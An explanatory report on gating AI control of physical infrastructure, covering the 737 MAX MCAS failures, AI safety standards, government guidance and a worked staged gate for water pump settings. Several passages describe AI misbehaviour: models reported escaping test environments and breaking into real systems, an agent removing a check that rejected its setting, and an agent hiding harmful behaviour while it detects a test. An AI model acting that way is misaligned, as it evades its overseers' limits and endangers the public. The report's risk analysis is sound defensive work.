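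The rating depended on the pilots responding quickly. Test guidance often allowed them one second to recognise a fault and three to react. In four seconds the stabilizer would move just over one degree, which they should have been able to correct. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported these times. The three seconds dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

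An MCAS failure in flight conditions outside the normal range was rated "hazardous", which limited its probability to one in 10 million. The safety assessment met this limit by counting a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so MCAS itself could fail as often as once in 10,000. The review called this use of the one in 1,000 figure non-standard.

The FAA was poorly placed to notice this. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 people, while about 1,500 people at Boeing did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents but later delegated it. Boeing did not update some documents to describe MCAS's extension to low speeds, and the description of MCAS was scattered over several others. The draft pilot manual also lost its information on MCAS, so the FAA staff who assessed training were not fully aware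 of the function. The review's members believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

### Three flights with a faulty sensor

| Flight | Error of the left sensor compared with the right | Crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | About 20° too high | Switched off the stabilizer's motor and adjusted it by hand | Landed safely |
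| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° too high | Countered more than 20 movements but did not fully counter the last few | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° too high | Apparently switched off the motor with the nose still pushed down, and later switched it back on | 157 people died |

The first two flights used the same aircraft. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit of flight 043, warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain saw the stabilizer moving by itself and switched off its motor. The stick shaker stayed on for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing speeds and altitudes but didn't mention the stick shaker or that he had switched off the motor, so the engineers who prepared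 the aircraft for its next flight did not learn what had kept it in the air.

Boeing had counted on the pilots as the protection layer against a wrong MCAS command. But the faulty sensor that triggered the command also set off alarms that made the problem harder for the pilots to recognise. This is a common cause failure, much like the one at Bellingham. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators, who concluded that the assumptions about pilots were wrong and did not fit the "major" rating.

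The pilots recovered from the fault on one of these three flights. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, and investigators chose them because two had crashed. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a rating based on the assumption that recovery was routine.

The rating also determined how reliable the sensor had to be. A sensor that gave a false high reading once in 100,000 hours would have met the limit for a major failure but exceeded the limit for a catastrophic one by a factor of 10,000. The fail-safe principle would also have ruled out relying on that sensor alone. Testing MCAS for longer against its specification would not have helped, because Boeing had designed it to push the nose down in response to a high reading.

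The FAA (2021) listed the problems Boeing had to fix before the aircraft could fly again, beginning with the single sensor and the repeated commands. According to Boeing, the redesigned MCAS acts only if both sensors agree and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. These changes reduced the function's authority without making it much more sophisticated.

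Boeing had rated the loss of MCAS as only "minor", so MCAS could stay off whenever the two sensors disagreed and leave the flying to the pilots. It therefore did not need a third sensor.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that regulators evaluate every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including its crew. An AI system that first advises a plant's operators and later changes the settings itself needs a new assessment of the same kind. Even if its software and error rate stay the same, operators who used to reject its bad advice now have to notice a bad setting after it has taken effect.

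### Machine learning in safety functions

Machine learning fits poorly into standards that rely on careful programming. In conventional safety software, an engineer can trace each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples and stores it as numbers, possibly millions of them. An assessor can check how the developers collected the examples and trained the system, but cannot tell from the numbers what it will do in every situation.

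The international standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed this in a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469. It distinguishes three uses of AI, which a water tank can illustrate:

- A camera system uses AI to recognise that the tank is about to overflow, and cuts the pump's power.
- AI runs the pump, and an ordinary float switch cuts the power if the level gets too high.
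- AI helps engineers design the program for a conventional cut-off.

The report offers guidance, not binding requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. They registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The examples part was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The British standards body BSI says the scope covers all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning and general advice on how security threats can affect safety.

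The float switch is the easiest of the three arrangements to justify. The owner needs strong evidence only for the switch, and a cautious estimate of how often the AI will make it necessary. The owner can replace the AI model with a better one without a new safety case for the switch, as long as the new model does not make dangerous errors more often and cannot change or disable the switch.

When AI helps design a conventional cut-off, engineers can test the finished program before installing it, and sometimes prove that it meets its specification, whoever or whatever wrote it. They still need to write the specification themselves or check it very carefully, because a program that correctly implements a wrong specification would still pass.

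The camera system needs its own evidence. Testing it on 3,000 pictures of nearly full tanks, the number needed for SIL 3, might take a few minutes. But 3,000 frames from one video are not independent trials, and they may not include any taken through a frosted lens. A separate check could protect the tank by cutting the power whenever the picture is unclear, but this would also stop the pump on frosty mornings.

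## Rules for letting AI act on physical systems

A safety standard sets a failure rate for a particular function in a particular plant. Frontier developers, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, can't set such a rate because they don't know whether a customer will connect a model to a pump or use it to write letters. Under their published safety frameworks, they mostly test whether a model has a dangerous ability.

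OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks AI abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before it releases the model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, similarly defines "critical capability levels" and calls for tests to detect when a model is approaching one.

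### Capability gates and reliability gates

A gate based on dangerous abilities and a gate based on failure rates can give opposite verdicts on the same test results. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over five attempts,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

chance of five successes = p⁵

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
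|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | over 99.999% | 95% |

As with PLCBench, a developer checking for a dangerous ability needs the middle column, and an owner choosing a system to run a plant needs the last column. A model that succeeds half the time has the ability for most purposes, but it should not run a plant alone.

Capability gates make sense for harms as large as blackouts, because a developer can't wait for several to happen before estimating how often its model helps cause one. But knowing that a system lacks dangerous abilities doesn't help much in predicting its ordinary mistakes. GPT-4o is far less capable than today's leading models, and it turned on a fan while trying to warm a miniature greenhouse. The controls that overfilled the Taum Sauk reservoir had no dangerous abilities.

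Reliability gates deal with such mistakes directly, because the owner knows the plant and can estimate how much harm an error would do. But they assume that a controller's errors are independent of the protections behind it. A model that is good at finding flaws in software might get around a limit that would stop any random error. Capability tests should therefore affect how much credit an owner gives each protection layer. If a developer finds that a model can break into industrial networks, a software limit on the controller's network no longer counts as an independent layer, although a float switch wired directly to the pump's power supply still does.

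Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues sent to NIST, proposes reliability gates for AI agents. An agent would have to reach set levels of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety before leaving the test environment. Its owner would then retest it regularly, because a supplier's update can change its reliability. The researchers add that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but is unacceptable for automation, where nobody does.

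The researchers expect owners of critical infrastructure to need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% for autonomous work, and no agent came close to that when they wrote in March 2026. An agent taking 10,000 actions a year would make ten errors a year at the lower rate and one every ten years at the higher rate. The right rate depends on how serious an error would be, so the researchers want NIST to set different requirements for different uses, as safety integrity levels do.

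### What governments advise plant owners

Plant owners received more specific advice in December 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the joint work of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance is voluntary and has four principles:

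1. Understand AI, including how it can fail and what staff need to know about it.
2. Consider whether AI suits the job better than established technology, and what happens to the plant's data.
3. Establish who is responsible for the AI, and test it thoroughly.
4. Build in oversight and ways for the AI to fail without disrupting critical operations.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models may not be reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information.

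How much this rules out depends on what counts as a safety decision. Cutting a pump's power when the tank is nearly full is clearly one. Choosing a target level of 5.5 metres instead of 5 probably isn't, provided that something else enforces the upper limit. Setting that limit is also a safety decision, so an owner who follows the advice can let a language model choose targets within a set range but not change that range.

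CISA and its partners also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. An AI's recommendations can go through the plant's normal procedure for approving changes, but when the AI acts directly, a problem can grow before operators notice it. The agencies therefore suggest requiring a person to step in at certain points, triggered for instance by a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor.

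Such triggers are probably more useful than having a person approve every change. An AI that makes 10,000 changes a year makes about 27 a day, and people who approve many requests can let most of the dangerous ones through, as Anthropic's test showed. If the triggers select 2% of changes, the operator gets about four a week and has time to review each one properly. But the triggers must be good at finding the dangerous changes, because nobody reviews the rest.

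The agencies want owners to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Staff should know how to bypass or replace the AI, and the plant's existing safety procedures should cover the new kinds of failure that AI brings. Like Bainbridge, the agencies warn that manual skills fade without use, so an owner who relies on manual control as a fallback has to make the staff practise it.

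The guidance gives no figure for any of these thresholds. Its worked example is an AI that predicts when a generator needs maintenance. The example sets numerical targets for the benefits, such as 25% less downtime, but requires only that false alarms be "rare". The agencies could hardly have chosen one error rate for every plant, but they could have shown owners how to calculate their own. Without that, two owners could follow the guidance and accept very different risks.

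### Stopping an AI and starting it again

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA addressed stopping and recovery in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that use them. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance followed a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations' systems.

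The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. One example is an agent manipulating physical actuators (devices such as valves and motors) without authorisation. Many ordinary errors fall outside this definition. An AI that misplaces a decimal point and sends a tank a target level of 52 metres has made a mistake within its task, but it causes a control incident if it then removes the check that rejected the target. A plant owner needs to record both kinds of event because either can flood a street.

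NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations decide in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, automate those responses, and build ways to quickly block or terminate an agent. Knight Capital had no such plan when its router failed.

Stopping an AI agent does not stop the equipment it controls. If the agent has just started a pump, the pump keeps running. A conventional controller normally keeps its latest settings when a language model stops responding. This is sensible after a lost connection, but not when staff have stopped the model because they suspect those settings are wrong. The stop button for a plant's AI should therefore also return the controller to stored default settings or put the process in a safe state.

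The Bellingham rupture and the Cruise collision showed that restarting a system needs at least as much care as stopping it. The October guidance has a separate practice for verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. Involving executives suits a training project better than a tank that could overflow within the hour. A plant might let any operator stop the AI but require a senior engineer to approve the restart.

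The agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to monitor an agent. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR, told Congress that frontier developers relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there was so much data. A plant's AI that makes 27 changes a day produces far less to check, and a short conventional program can compare every change with fixed limits.

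Stopping an AI agent does not undo its actions, and some of them cannot be reversed. In May 2026, CISA and agencies from four other countries released general guidance on AI agents, which the AI company TinyFish quotes as advising owners to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. By that standard, an owner could let an AI set the target water level in a tank well before letting it set the chlorine dose, because an operator can lower the water level but cannot take back over-chlorinated water that has reached people's taps.

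### The EU AI Act and critical infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and it regulates most systems according to their purpose rather than their capability. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

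The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without, such as equipment that monitors water pressure. By that description, an AI that cuts a pump's power when the tank is nearly full would count as a safety component, but an AI that runs the pump might not, even though its mistakes could make the tank overflow. But the 2024 Act's general definition also included components whose failure endangers people or property, which could well describe the AI that runs the pump. Draft guidelines from the European Commission give practical examples of what is and is not high-risk, but the examples are not presented as exhaustive.

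A listed use can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). A supplier that relies on this exception must document its reasons before selling the system. An AI that only prepares information for an engineer might qualify, but those reasons may no longer hold if the owner later lets it act directly.

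For a high-risk system, the supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its training data, prepare technical documentation and make the system log its operation automatically. People must be able to oversee the system, and its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must be appropriate to its purpose. Before putting the system on the market, the supplier must assess whether it meets these requirements. For critical infrastructure, the supplier can do this without an outside body. The organisation using the system must assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep the logs.

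None of these obligations applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, left the obligations unchanged but removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules. The European Commission can instead set requirements for that AI under the Machinery Regulation. Software that protects a town's water network may therefore face different rules from similar software built into a machine.

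The Act sets no maximum failure rate. The supplier has to declare how accurate the system is, but the Act's word "appropriate" leaves room for argument about whether that is good enough. The logs could be more useful than the declaration, because an owner who records every change an AI makes and investigates which were wrong can calculate an error rate.

### A staged gate for pump settings

None of these rules tells an owner how much authority a particular error rate justifies, but the harm formula can. Consider an AI that would change a water company's pump settings 10,000 times a year. The company will tolerate expected harm of $50,000 a year, and a trial has shown with 95% confidence that fewer than one change in 1,000 is wrong. Then

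maximum damage per error = tolerable harm ÷ (changes × error rate)

$50,000 ÷ (10,000 × 0.001) = $5,000

The company could reach that point in three stages.

Under an **advice-only** rule, the AI recommends each change, and the existing controller or an operator decides whether to make it. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 recommendations without an error, or about 110 days. Engineers have to define an error before the trial starts, for example as any setting that would have taken a tank outside its permitted range. They then have to check every recommendation against that definition.

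The gate will sometimes reject a good system. An AI that is wrong once in 10,000 times has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 recommendations. If the company plans for about 4,700 recommendations and allows one error, the same AI passes 92% of the time with the same confidence in the result, but the trial takes nearly six months.

**Narrow limits.** The AI changes settings itself, but a fixed program rejects any change that could cause more than, say, $1,000 of damage. Expected harm is then at most $10,000 a year. This stage tests how the AI handles the results of its own decisions, which the first stage could not test. The AI can also recommend larger changes without making them, which gives the company evidence for the next stage.

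After the AI makes another 3,000 changes without an error and gives good recommendations for the larger changes, the company raises the limit to $5,000 of damage per error.

Equipment has to enforce these caps, and it can fail. Suppose every wrong change would overfill a tank if the cut-off at the rim failed, the cut-off fails once in 100 demands, and an overflow costs $200,000. Ten errors a year would then cause an average of 0.1 overflows, or $20,000 of expected harm. That leaves $30,000 for everything else, so the cap for each error that the cut-off stops falls to about $3,000. Like the capital limits in the US Market Access Rule, the cap must be under the company's control, and the AI must not be able to change it.

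| Situation | Changes per year | Error rate assumed | Damage per error | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow limits | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Wider limits | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| New model, same limits | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| New model, tighter limits | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | $500 | $50,000 |
| Ten times the use, same limits | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
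| Ten times the use, tighter limits | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $50,000 |

When the supplier replaces the model, the old trial is no longer good evidence, but the company can raise the new model's limits in stages. After 300 recommendations without an error, which take 11 days, it can assume an error rate below 1 in 100 and let the new model work under a $500 cap. It can restore the $5,000 cap after 3,000 changes. If a new model arrives every four months, each one will have less than two weeks under the full limits before it is replaced, so the company might prefer to skip some updates.

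Replaying old situations is much faster. At two seconds each, a new model can process 3,000 recorded cases in under two hours. But those records show the conditions that followed the old model's decisions, and the new model may lead the plant into different ones. A replay can rule out a bad model, but passing one shouldn't be enough to restore the full limits.

Expected harm can also rise without any change to the AI. If the company installs it at nine more plants of the same size, expected harm rises to $500,000 unless the cap falls to $500 or the company can show an error rate below 1 in 10,000. Showing that takes 30,000 changes without an error, which would take three years at one plant but less than four months at ten. The company could reasonably argue that ten plants should be allowed to cause ten times as much harm as one if the harms are separate. But the plants share a model, so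 one fault could affect all of them on the same day.

The company also needs a rule for returning to the old controller, such as doing so after four errors within 30 days. If the AI's error rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of reaching four errors in a given 30-day period is about 1%. If the rate has risen to 1 in 100, the chance is about 96%, and the fourth error comes after about 15 days on average. The company would lose up to $20,000 by then, provided the caps hold and somebody notices the errors.

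### Whether gates can be trusted

A supplier can make such a gate easier to pass in several ways. It can repeat the trial until it succeeds. An AI with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of passing the first time, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten trials. The supplier can also count trivial actions. If it adds 90,000 hourly confirmations that a setting should stay the same, ten errors in 10,000 changes become ten in 100,000, but the plant suffers the same damage.

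Clear definitions and a record of every trial, including failed ones, would prevent both tricks. An outside assessor who can see the raw logs also helps. The October guidance recommends independent auditors, and Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI depend on a small group of research organisations for their safety tests. Boeing's part in certifying the 737 MAX showed that the same concern applies in industry.

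Even when a trial is run honestly, its results can differ from later operation. For most pump controllers, the likely reasons are ordinary, such as a hard winter or a new type of sensor. Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, raises the more troubling possibility that an agent that can detect a test may suppress harmful behaviour until the test ends. The advice-only stage would be easy to recognise as a test because the AI's recommendations never take effect. More trials of the same kind would not solve this, since an agent that behaves well in 3,000 trials can do so in 30,000. The fixed limits would still work as long as the agent cannot change or get around them, so the company should test the limits as thoroughly as it tests the AI.

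Expected harm can also obscure the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose one error in 10,000 gets past every cap and does $50 million of damage. At ten errors a year, that happens about once in 1,000 years and doubles the expected harm from $50,000 to $100,000. A trial of 3,000 changes would almost certainly not reveal it. The company therefore needs a separate limit on how often it will accept the worst outcome, similar to the limits engineers set with safety integrity levels. If it will accept one such disaster in 100,000 years, its protections may fail at most once in a million errors. Even the highest integrity level does not require a single safety function to be that reliable. The company would need several independent layers of protection, or it could prevent the AI from changing any setting that could cause the disaster.

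Gates also cause harm when they delay an AI that is safer than the people it would replace. If operators get 1% of changes wrong and each error does $5,000 of damage, they cause $500,000 of harm a year, and an AI with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would cause $50,000. Keeping that AI in an advisory role for 110 days costs about $136,000 in avoidable damage, or less if operators follow its better recommendations. Waymo's crash record shows that such a gap between people and machines is possible.

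Before the trial, though, the company doesn't know which kind of AI it has. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, it would cause $2.5 million of harm a year, and using it for the 110 days would cost about $600,000 more than leaving the operators in charge. If these are the only two possibilities, skipping the trial makes financial sense only if the company is more than 82% sure it has the good AI.

Narrow limits make this choice easier. With a $500 cap on damage, even the bad AI would cause $250,000 of harm a year, half as much as the operators cause now. But the same cap would reduce the harm the operators cause to $50,000, so the company should install the cap whether or not it buys the AI.
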